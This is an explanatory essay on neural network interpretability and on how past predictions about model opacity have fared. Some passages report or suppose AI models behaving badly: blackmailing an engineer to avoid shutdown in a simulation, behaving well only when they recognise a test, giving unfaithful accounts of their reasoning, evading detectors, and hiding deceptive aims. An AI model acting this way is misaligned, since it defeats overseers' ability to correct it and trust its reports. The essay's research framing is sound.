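# Progress in neural network interpretability measured against early predictions of opacity

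## What makes a neural network opaque, and what counts as understanding one

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that an automatic process sets. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks that take in text and predict how it continues. Their developers can read every weight and record every intermediate number the program computes while it answers a question, but they may still be unable to say why it gave that answer. A network is opaque when people have all of its numbers but don't know why it produces a given output. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to reduce this opacity by explaining a network's behaviour through the computations inside it.

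### How training produces weights that nobody wrote

Engineers choose a network's layout, the text it learns from and a measure of error. The weights, billions of them in a modern language model, start as random values. During training the network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have made the correct token more probable, and adjusts all the weights a little accordingly. After enough repetitions the network can write essays and computer code, but nobody decided what any particular weight should do. As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

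In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, contrasts AI models with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, but nobody wrote the rule that makes a model choose one word over another when it summarises a financial document. He compares training a model to growing a plant, where the gardener controls the water, light and trellis but not the plant's exact shape.

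On the podcast AXRP in 2023, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda likened the field's work to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form, the machine instructions that a computer runs. The comparison probably understates the difficulty, because a trained network never had source code for anyone to understand, and there may be no tidy version of the network to find.

### What happens inside a model while it answers

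Weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the temporary numbers the model computes from a particular input, and they change with every token.

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. It turns each token into a list of numbers, typically thousands long, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that a pronoun late in a sentence can draw on a name near the start. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the list at each position separately. Neither part replaces the list. Each computes an update and adds it on, and this running total is the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, the state after layer L is:

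h(L) = h(0) + [attention(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [attention(L) + MLP(L)]

Here h(0) is the token's starting list. After the last layer the model converts the total into a probability for each possible next token.

The additive structure lets researchers isolate what one component contributed, remove it, and watch how the output changes. But every component writes into the same few thousand numbers, which are unlabeled.

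### Features, probes and steering

A neuron is a single unit in a layer, with one activation value at a time. Most neurons in language models respond to several concepts with nothing obvious in common, which researchers call polysemanticity. Neurons that stand for one concept would be easier to interpret, but they are rare in language models. Early work on image networks found some neurons that seemed to stand for one concept, such as a neuron for cars that drew on neurons for wheels.

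Directions have proved a better unit of analysis than neurons. A list of activations is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of proportions across the numbers. The classic example comes from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Taking the list for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen", which suggests that the space contains a direction for gender. A feature is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a concept the network uses. In their survey, Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the presence of the concept and that changing the activation change the associated behaviour.

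Researchers look for the first of these with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one chosen concept. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a small example with three neurons. If their average activations while a model processes text about cats are 0.8, 0 and 0.35, those proportions define a candidate cat direction. New activations that point close to that direction count as evidence that the cat concept is active. The probe's accuracy depends on its training examples, so if they all concern pets, it may miss cats in zoology.

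Steering addresses the second condition. The researcher adds a direction to the model's activations, or subtracts it, and observes what the model does. Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

### Superposition

A single neuron can respond to unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent many features.

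In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of artificial features into a shorter list of numbers and rebuild the original. One such network had to fit five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When all five were always active, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

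How many features a network represents depends on a trade-off. Each extra feature lets the network rebuild more of its input, but features that are not at right angles interfere with one another. The interference does less harm when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together. The networks also needed a step that turns negative values into zero, which filters out much of the remaining noise. Without that step, the benefit of representing more features than dimensions never outweighed the interference.

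**Example: three concepts in two neurons**

Suppose a network has to store the concepts "Paris", "rust" and "violin" in two neurons whose values can be positive or negative. If the three are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with 120 degrees between each direction and the next. The neurons then take these values:

| Active concepts | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
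|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| rust | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| violin | −0.50 | −0.87 |
| Paris and rust | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| all three | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| none | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A researcher who watches only neuron 1 cannot tell rust from violins, since both give −0.50. Neuron 2's highest values all come from text about rust, so the researcher might label it the rust neuron. But its value is 0.87 for rust, with or without Paris, and −0.87 for violins. If the researcher deletes it to remove the concept of rust, the network also loses its ability to tell rust from violins.

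Reading along the directions works much better. We measure a concept by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching number in the concept's row and adding the two products. When only rust is active, this gives 1 for rust and −0.5 for each of the others. Setting negative values to zero then gives the correct answer, 1 for rust and 0 for the others. When Paris and rust are both active, each measures 0.5 instead of 1, and when all three concepts are active, they cancel and each measures 0. Such errors do little harm if they are rare. If each concept appears independently in one passage out of a hundred, two or more appear together in about three passages out of ten thousand.

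**More dimensions, far more directions**

Two neurons leave little room for nearly perpendicular directions, but larger spaces hold many more. A space of d dimensions has at most d directions that are all exactly perpendicular to each other, while the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with d. This is because the overlap between two random directions is a sum of d small products, some positive and some negative, which mostly cancel. On a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical, the typical overlap is about 1 divided by the square root of d, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. Large overlaps become exponentially unlikely as d grows. A standard bound shows that a space of 10,000 dimensions can hold more than 70 billion directions, with every pair within six degrees of a right angle.

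A network can store and still recover only a limited number of features. Elhage and colleagues note that this number grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, multiplied by a factor that rises as the features get rarer. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, treats rare features as natural candidates for superposition. This is a difficulty for safety work, where the concept of interest may become active only in unusual circumstances.

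Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. The survey by Barez and colleagues cites work showing that neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. It also lists concepts that networks seem to store as curves or other shapes rather than as single directions. Tools that look for directions may therefore miss some of what a model uses.

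### Internal states and written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is text that the model outputs, though it looks like a view of the model's internals. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future AI agents…* that the text goes onto a scratch pad and then back through all the layers to produce the next step. Developers monitor the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but some newer designs do part of their reasoning without writing it down.

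A model's written account of its reasoning can differ from the computation that produced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where it did. In one, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found features that worked like entries in a lookup table, for sums such as "something near 36 plus something near 60", alongside features that calculated. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. In another case, experimenters put a suggested answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using such hints about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

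Written reasoning still has some value as evidence, but researchers have to check it against something else, most obviously the network's activations.

### Three levels of success

Claims to have understood a network vary a great deal in strength. They fall into three levels, in rising order of difficulty.

**Detection** means showing that a concept is active inside the model at a given moment. Anthropic found, for example, that once "France" is active inside Claude, the model can supply the country's capital, currency or continent. A probe that reliably picks up deception would also count as detection.

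**Explanation** means identifying the mechanism behind a behaviour: which internal states led to which others, and how they produced the output. Correlation is not enough. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If activations in some layer predict refusal, a researcher may conclude that refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If editing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown a causal effect under the conditions of the test. This still does not show that they are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of attack.

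**Verification** means establishing, to a stated confidence, what a model is aiming at, including that it has no dangerous hidden aim. Showing that no such aim exists is much harder, because the claim covers every input the model might receive. Tests of behaviour can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out. Elhage and colleagues argue that listing all of a network's features would be a promising way to rule problems out, since researchers could then begin to show that certain kinds of mechanism do not exist. A list of neurons would be enough if every neuron represented one concept, but superposition means that many do not. Sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that extract features in bulk, are one attempt to get the list another way. Even with a complete list, researchers would still need to study how features combine, because an aim may lie in the combination.

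The effort required to understand a network matters at every level. On AXRP, Nanda described a sliding scale. At one end, he thought it would be reasonably useful if a large team could spend two years looking for signs of misalignment in a single system. Further along, a day's work would give a reasonable idea of whether a system is deceptive.

**Example: a model that declines to cheat**

A developer asks a model to fix a program and lets it run tests on the result. By mistake, the model also has permission to edit the tests, so it could pass them without fixing anything. In a hundred runs it never does. The developer wants to know whether to trust it with less supervision.

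A colleague applies a probe for the concept of cheating, and it responds strongly whenever the model opens the test file. The probe has detected the concept, but the result has several possible explanations. The model may recognize the shortcut and avoid it because the user wants a working program, or because the situation resembles a safety test. Or the file may contain a comment about cheating.

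The colleague then subtracts the direction for "this is a test" and repeats the runs. If the model starts to edit the file, its apparent suspicion of a test was part of why it had left the file alone. If nothing changes, and careful tracing finds a path from "the user wants working code" to leaving the file alone, that path is a reassuring explanation of this behaviour on this task, but it does not verify the model's goal. A model might serve its users well because that is its goal, or because good service keeps it in use while it pursues something else, and the same path could appear in both cases. A goal that the model had no occasion to act on during the task might leave no trace in these activations.

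Real tests have run into the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds material for blackmail. In some runs where Claude did not blackmail anyone, a tool that translates activations into text produced text describing the scenario as constructed, though Claude had not written this itself. In a related experiment recounted by Astral Codex Ten, researchers suppressed every concept of fakeness they could find inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its blackmail rate rose from 0 to 7 per cent. The suppression may have been incomplete or had other effects, so the 7 per cent rate is an uncertain guide to what the model would do if it took the situation to be real.

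## The predictions: opaque networks and roadmaps for reading them

Years before the tools in these experiments existed, researchers disagreed about whether anyone would ever settle such questions. Some published programmes for reading networks from the inside, while others wrote that the work would come too late. Both groups' statements have known dates, but evidence can support or contradict only some of them, because several authors were describing hopes and few gave a deadline for their predictions.

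### The black-box view

The oldest prediction, which has no single author, was that neural networks were inscrutable "black boxes" whose insides were impossible to understand. Amodei recalls this as the conventional wisdom for decades, though he doesn't name anyone who held it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives his account some support by contrasting its results with the "typical picture of neural networks as a black box". It also describes a field divided over a fairly modest claim, that single neurons respond to things a person could name. Many researchers took this for granted, while others thought that earlier reports of such neurons were mistaken, or that image networks responded mainly to texture.

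A single correct explanation of one interesting behaviour would refute the literal black-box view. A weaker version, that nobody will understand a large network well enough to rely on the explanation, is much harder to refute. It is unclear from Amodei's recollection which version people held.

### Olah's programme, 2019 and 2020

Chris Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI and later left with Amodei and others to found Anthropic. An early record of his views on safety is *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which the researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), published on 1 November 2019 after a long exchange with Olah. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a single AI system as smart as any person.

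According to Hubinger, Olah believed that with enough effort, people could turn a whole network into human-readable code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network rather than just an approximation.

Olah also predicted how the difficulty of interpretation would change as models improved. He thought very simple models are easy to interpret, while somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. More powerful networks then become easier again. Olah had found the image network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected the trend to continue until models reached about human level, after which their concepts would stay crisp but become alien. Hubinger guessed that people with AI assistance might still be able to interpret models beyond that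 point.

Olah ranked auditing highest among the uses of interpretability. Before releasing a model, developers would inspect what it had learned and discard the model if they found something dangerous. His team measured its progress with a game. One researcher alters a network so that, for instance, it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the pictures the network gets wrong. Olah hoped that reliable success at this would carry over to alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The post limits the claim to cases where the AI isn't actively trying to deceive the tools, but a model with a dangerous hidden aim is the most likely to do so.

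In March 2020 Olah and his colleagues published three claims, after thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons:

- **Features:** features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
- **Circuits:** weights connect features into circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand.
- **Universality:** "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

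They stated these claims strongly on purpose, following the precedent of three claims about cells from 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, but the third was badly wrong.

They proposed testing whether someone understands a circuit by having them predict what happens when its weights change. Their main example was a group of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves. By reading the weights, they found that each neuron responds to simpler curve detections at every point along its arc. They then set weights by hand to carry out the same procedure, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals.

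Polysemantic neurons, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, were harder to handle. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relationships that researchers can't consider separately. Olah and colleagues hoped to untangle such neurons or to train networks without them.

Of the claims in "Zoom In", universality had the least evidence. A couple of simple features recurred in several image networks, which the paper called anecdotal evidence. A proper test would look for matching features across several layers of many networks and check whether similar weights connect them. The paper didn't specify what share would have to match. It said circuits research could survive if universality turned out to be false, though researchers might then have to study a few important models one at a time.

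The link from circuits to safety was the least specific part. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that a statement about a circuit covers far less than a statement about a model's behaviour. They thought researchers could break the larger statements into smaller ones "with sufficient effort", but did not estimate how much.

### Yudkowsky's objections, 2021 and 2022

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a powerful AI system built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. In early September 2021, when asked about the safety community in an online chat with mostly anonymous participants, he said that Olah "is going to get far too little done far too late". He predicted that when AGI arrived, researchers would have an interesting picture of an attention pattern in layer 47, while the question they needed to answer would be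 "okay but was the AGI plotting to kill us or not". In effect, he predicted that researchers would manage some detection and perhaps some explanation, but not verification.

His complaint was about speed. He called Olah exceptional in the field for doing work that was on a path to anything important. Later in the chat he made a stronger claim, that people would face a "completely inscrutable model" with "no idea how to read what goes on inside its head". If researchers can read a good deal of what an AGI is computing but can't tell whether it is plotting, the stronger claim is wrong even though the remark about layer 47 is right.

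Neither claim has a date. Both come due when AGI arrives, and people disagree about what would count as AGI.

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster. Four of the items contain different predictions about opacity.

In **item 25**, he wrote that nobody knew what was going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices", and that graphs of attention didn't help anyone tell whether the system was planning to kill people. This described the state of knowledge at the time. It is a forecast only if he expected it to stay true, and his remarks in 2021 suggest he did.

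**Item 26** assumes that interpretability tools work, at least on a system still too weak to kill everyone. Yudkowsky held that finding such a system's plan to kill people would not show anyone how to build a stronger system that had no such plan, and that a less careful developer would go ahead anyway. To refute this prediction, developers would have to find a dangerous aim and use what they learned to build a stronger system that lacked it, so better tools alone would not be enough.

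In **item 27**, Yudkowsky predicted that training a model against a detector of unaligned thoughts would produce partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Researchers can test this on existing models, but he gave no proportions, so almost any mixture of the two effects fits his wording. Olah and his coauthors had already warned of the same danger when they proposed giving models feedback on how they reach decisions. Hubinger's post quotes their warning that this "may lead to the model fooling us".

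In **item 33**, Yudkowsky claims that an AI's thoughts aren't built from human concepts and are "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He applied this to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and thought it very likely that little inside it would translate into human terms even if people could see past the numbers. Olah also expected alien concepts, but only in models above human level. They therefore disagree about models at or below human level, where researchers can already look for evidence.

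Yudkowsky didn't claim that any of this was impossible in principle, and he thought people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He didn't ask for mathematical proof, and said he would accept a powerful AGI that did some vital task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. A method could therefore count against his forecast without giving certainty.

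### Aims without deadlines

By 2023 Olah was at Anthropic and working on language models, where superposition had made the structure much harder to find. That May, *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described what his team hoped to do if it could overcome superposition. He called the ideas "extremely speculative and uncertain". The most ambitious was to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Machine learning usually measures average performance, which can't support such a claim. Olah saw a possible path if researchers could solve superposition and analyse very large models, since they could then make the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues had proposed. He said the approach had a significant chance of failing, and set no date.

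Size was a problem, since a large model might have far more features than anyone could read about. Olah hoped the features would be organised, because people can understand a large database if it has a clear structure. Curve detectors in image networks, for example, come in families that cover every orientation. Another option was to have AI do the analysis. He thought this might be the best way to keep up with AI progress, but asked how far people could trust the auditing model. He also worried that such audits might fail in the same situations as other safety methods.

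Two weeks earlier, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had tried automating explanations of neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 write explanations of what made neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model, activate, and scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations. According to The Decoder, they covered all 307,200 neurons, and about 1,000 explanations, roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8. Even a high score did not show what caused a neuron to activate or what its activation did later in the network.

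### OpenAI's four-year plan

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment*, with the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then.

The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to work out how to align stronger systems. The team would first have to establish that this researcher was trustworthy. They would use automated interpretability to search its internals for problems, and test their methods on models they had deliberately trained to be misaligned. A footnote added that a solution must include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety communities. That standard leaves room for argument about who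 has to be convinced, but most of the roadmaps offer less.

About three weeks later, Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, gave a more detailed schedule in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview on the AXRP podcast hosted by Filan (2023). The team planned to have a good idea by mid-2025 of which techniques could align the automated researcher, to mostly finish the researcher by mid-2026 if AI was capable enough by then, and to solve the whole problem by mid-2027. Leike said the team would have to tell the public if it missed the goal.

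He was cautious about interpretability, calling it "neither necessary, nor sufficient". He thought there was a good chance of solving alignment by studying behaviour alone, so success by 2027 would not have shown that anyone could read a network. As of July 2023 he saw no "slam dunk" results on language models. He told Filan that he would be impressed if researchers examined a reward model (a model that scores another model's answers during training) the size of GPT-4 and learned something new about it. Discovering that it rewarded unwanted behaviour would be especially useful. One of his greatest worries was that developers wouldn't know how aligned their systems were, and would face commercial pressure to release one that was probably fine.

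The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. OpenAI said it would integrate the work more deeply into its research teams (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), six people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to the promised share. One of them said OpenAI never explained whether the pledge meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the final year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

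The original deadline is still some months away. If it passes without a solution, that will be weak evidence that the plan could not have worked, because the team assigned to it stopped work in its first year.

### Amodei's target and his bet

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that, on its current trajectory, interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, which is between April 2030 and April 2035 counting from the essay. He called this an "MRI for AI".

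Amodei described the long-term aim as a "brain scan" with a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues. These include tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, flaws that let users get around a model's safeguards, and the model's overall strengths and weaknesses. This is the fullest description in these documents of what a finished tool should find, though he did not quantify "high probability". "By 2027" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the start or the end of that year.

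Amodei thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If they did, and the scan took the full ten years to build, developers would run such systems for eight or nine years without it. He called it basically unacceptable to be totally ignorant of how they work. He hoped export controls on chips would give the United States a one- or two-year lead, part of which it could use for interpretability work.

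### Which claims evidence can settle

Goals and forecasts can fail for different reasons. Someone may announce a goal they don't expect to reach, and may miss it because a company cut the budget. Superalignment's deadline and Anthropic's target for 2027 were goals, while *Interpretability Dreams* stated aspirations with no deadline. Amodei's bet was a forecast, as were Yudkowsky's 2021 remarks and Olah's expectation that concepts would become clearer up to human level. The claims in *Zoom In* were hypotheses about networks in general.

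Several claims are too vague to score as written. The belief that people could turn a network into readable code includes no limit on effort, so no failure could refute it. Whether features are the "fundamental" unit depends on what the word means. "Completely inscrutable" is almost certainly false if it means that nobody can read any part of a network, and hard to assess otherwise. Nobody can score the black-box view without first choosing a version of it. Item 26 is precise enough, but fully testing it would require a dangerous system.

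Other claims become testable once people agree on a measure, and the choice of measure can decide the result.

**Example: detecting "most model problems"**

Suppose auditors examine 80 models. Forty have no known problem, 30 have a simple fault, such as flattering users, and ten have a hidden goal that the experimenters trained into them. The auditors find 28 of the simple faults and two of the hidden goals. That is 30 of the 40 problems, or 75 per cent, which is "most". But they missed eight hidden goals, the problems that matter most for verification. If they also raised false alarms on 20 of the 40 sound models, two in every five alarms were wrong, and few developers would call the method reliable.

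The experimenters know how many problems there were because they planted them. Nobody knows the total for an ordinary model, so nobody can calculate what share of its problems the auditors found.

The table gives a reasonable reading of each claim. Where an author stated no test, the conditions for a hit or a miss are interpretations.

| Author | Date | Claim | Deadline | Hit | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
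| Conventional view, according to Amodei | Before Olah's work | Nobody can understand networks from the inside | None | No explanation of any substantial behaviour holds up | Explanations correctly predict the effects of edits |
| Olah, according to Hubinger | November 2019 | People can turn a whole network into readable, faithful code | None | Someone does it for a capable network | None possible, since effort has no limit |
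| Olah, according to Hubinger | November 2019 | Concepts become clearer up to about human level, then alien | None; depends on capability | Readability rises, then falls above human level | Readability falls well before human level, or never falls |
| Olah and colleagues | March 2020 | Features are the fundamental unit and people can understand them | None | Features account for most of what networks compute | Important computations don't break down into features |
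| Olah and colleagues | March 2020 | People can understand circuits | None | Researchers predict what editing the weights will do | Such predictions regularly fail |
| Olah and colleagues | March 2020 | Similar features and circuits form across models | None | The same features and connections recur in many networks | Most are specific to one network |
| Yudkowsky | September 2021 | Interpretability will achieve too little, too late | Arrival of AGI | Nobody can tell whether the AGI is plotting | A method with known reliability answers the question in time |
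| Yudkowsky, item 25 | June 2022 | Nobody knows what is going on inside; attention graphs don't reveal plans | None; describes 2022 | The description remains true of later models | Tools reveal whether a model is planning harm |
| Yudkowsky, item 26 | June 2022 | Finding a dangerous plan in a weaker system doesn't make a stronger one safe | None | Developers find a plan but can't build a stronger system without one | What they find lets them build a safe stronger system |
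| Yudkowsky, item 27 | June 2022 | Training against a detector partly teaches models to evade it | None | The detector falls silent while the unwanted thoughts continue | The thoughts disappear, and independent methods confirm it |
| Yudkowsky, item 33 | June 2022 | AI thoughts are alien, already in GPT-3 | None | Little of what models compute translates into human concepts | Most of it translates, and edits confirm the translation |
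| Olah | May 2023 | Aspiration: support claims such as "a model will never lie" | None | Someone justifies such a claim for a large model | None possible without a date |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Goal: solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | Mid-2027 | The machine learning and safety communities accept a solution | The date passes without one |
| Amodei | April 2025 | Goal: interpretability reliably detects most model problems | 2027 | Audits find most problems, including hidden goals, with few false alarms | Audits miss most problems or raise too many false alarms |
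| Amodei | April 2025 | Forecast: a reliable "MRI for AI" that works on very advanced systems | April 2030 to April 2035 | A routine scan finds deception, power-seeking and other listed problems | No such scan exists by April 2035 |

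## What theory says about verifying a goal from the inside

If nobody could verify a model's goal even with perfect tools, several of the misses in this table would be certain in advance. Hubinger came close to arguing that such verification is impossible in a comment under Yudkowsky's 2022 list. He wrote that, because of Rice's theorem, it is impossible in general to use interpretability tools to select models with a particular behavioural property.

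### Rice's theorem and single networks

By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

To see why, suppose a checker could always tell from a program's code whether it ever prints an insult. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints an insult. The new program prints an insult exactly when P finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program, so no such checker can exist, even with full access to the code. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use the theorem to prove that no procedure can decide for an arbitrary AI model whether its outputs meet a non-trivial standard of alignment.

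These results have little bearing on a particular network. They rule out a method that works on every program, including programs designed to defeat it, but a developer needs an answer about only one program. Many programs are easy to check, such as those without loops, which always finish.

A transformer also performs a fixed number of operations for each token and then stops. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) finds undecidability only for architectures that can run any program. For feedforward networks, which pass information through a fixed series of layers, checking all inputs is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a manageable time. This is also a worst-case result, but trying every input is infeasible in practice because, with 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 tokens. An agent that can write itself notes of unlimited length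 is closer to a general program, so checking all its inputs may be undecidable.

Hubinger added that developers might still check a mechanistic property that implies the behavioural one. For example, a program written in a simple language can't delete files if it contains no instruction for deleting them, and anyone can search the code for that instruction. This test would reject some harmless programs, such as one that never reaches the instruction, but it wouldn't pass one that deletes files. Melo and colleagues show that people can build provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proved aligned, and they conclude that alignment should come from a system's architecture. Gradient descent doesn't build networks from parts with known effects, so for current models somebody would have to find a suitable property after training.

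Hubinger also claimed that even arbitrarily good tools couldn't verify a model's safety without access to the process that trained it. A deceptive model might influence its own training and use encryption to hide its deception, so that nobody could read it from the finished weights. The case is hypothetical, but unlike Rice's theorem it concerns a single model. It matters most for outside auditors, who may receive only the weights.

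### Several explanations for one network

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if a model can recognise a test, good behaviour in a finite set of tests doesn't show whether it is aligned underneath.

Looking inside a network can settle some questions that testing its behaviour cannot. He, Wu and colleagues (*Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026) built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain, whose outputs match exactly at a chosen delay, so no number of input-output tests at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

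But the internal evidence may also fit several explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on a network small enough to search thoroughly. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

In one search, the researchers started from the network and listed the parts that could compute XOR on their own. They then listed the consistent ways to read each part's neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. They found 85 parts with an average of about 536 readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

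In the other search, the researchers started with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if replacing their values with those from another input changed the output just as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had matches, 159 in total. Most of the explanations from the two searches are incompatible with one another.

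When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found in the first search rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once lowered the count, up to about four gates. Language models learn many tasks, so tiny networks trained on one task may exaggerate the problem.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses to the problem that more than one explanation can fit the same network. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions, and interpretability researchers could likewise accept any explanation that lets them predict and control a network. They could also set a stricter standard, for instance by requiring an explanation to account for every internal state and justify whatever it leaves out. Choosing the simplest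 explanation still left more than one candidate in these experiments.

For verification, whether the explanations agree about safety matters more than how many there are. If they disagree about why a model serves its users well, the developer has to know which is right.

Evidence from language models is mixed. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Anna and Tom left, Tom handed the keys to". Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published analysis settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit, and used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Two statements chosen at random differed 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers. Some of the disagreement came from circuit size, but 27 per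 cent of pairs still differed when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and only the layers they pointed to. The circuits were still more consistent than random ones. The study covers one model and one task.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons for each of several two-step questions, such as one whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. Overwriting the neurons often changed the model's answer from the correct one to the intermediate step, which in this example is Simba. For 17 of the 28 questions where this worked, two groups with no neuron in common could each cause the change. This was true of 13 of the 15 questions on which the model was less confident, but only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs another test.

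A narrower claim can avoid the problem. The claim that some pair of attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention part) is enough to carry the answer may be true of many pairs, and nobody has to decide which is the real mechanism. He and colleagues audited 223 claims of this form in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and certified 220, using a method with at most a 5 per cent chance of asserting a false claim. These guarantees hold for the kinds of prompt the researchers sampled, which may not include the rare situation that would activate a hidden aim.

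### Proofs about very small networks

A mathematical proof can cover every input of a stated kind. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) produced such proofs for 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The models read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest with an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent.

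The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible sequences and count the correct answers. This gives the exact figure, but takes too much computation for larger models and longer inputs. Understanding the mechanism lets a prover skip cases. By reading the weights, the researchers found that a model gives any number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to, and that the order of the numbers hardly matters.

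They used the model's structure to prove that, if it handles certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers correctly, it handles the related sequences correctly too. Shorter proofs check less still and assume the worst about whatever they skip. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies. Four of them gave these average results:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
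| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with up to three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Group similar cases and bound parts of the model separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without using the fact that some parts barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

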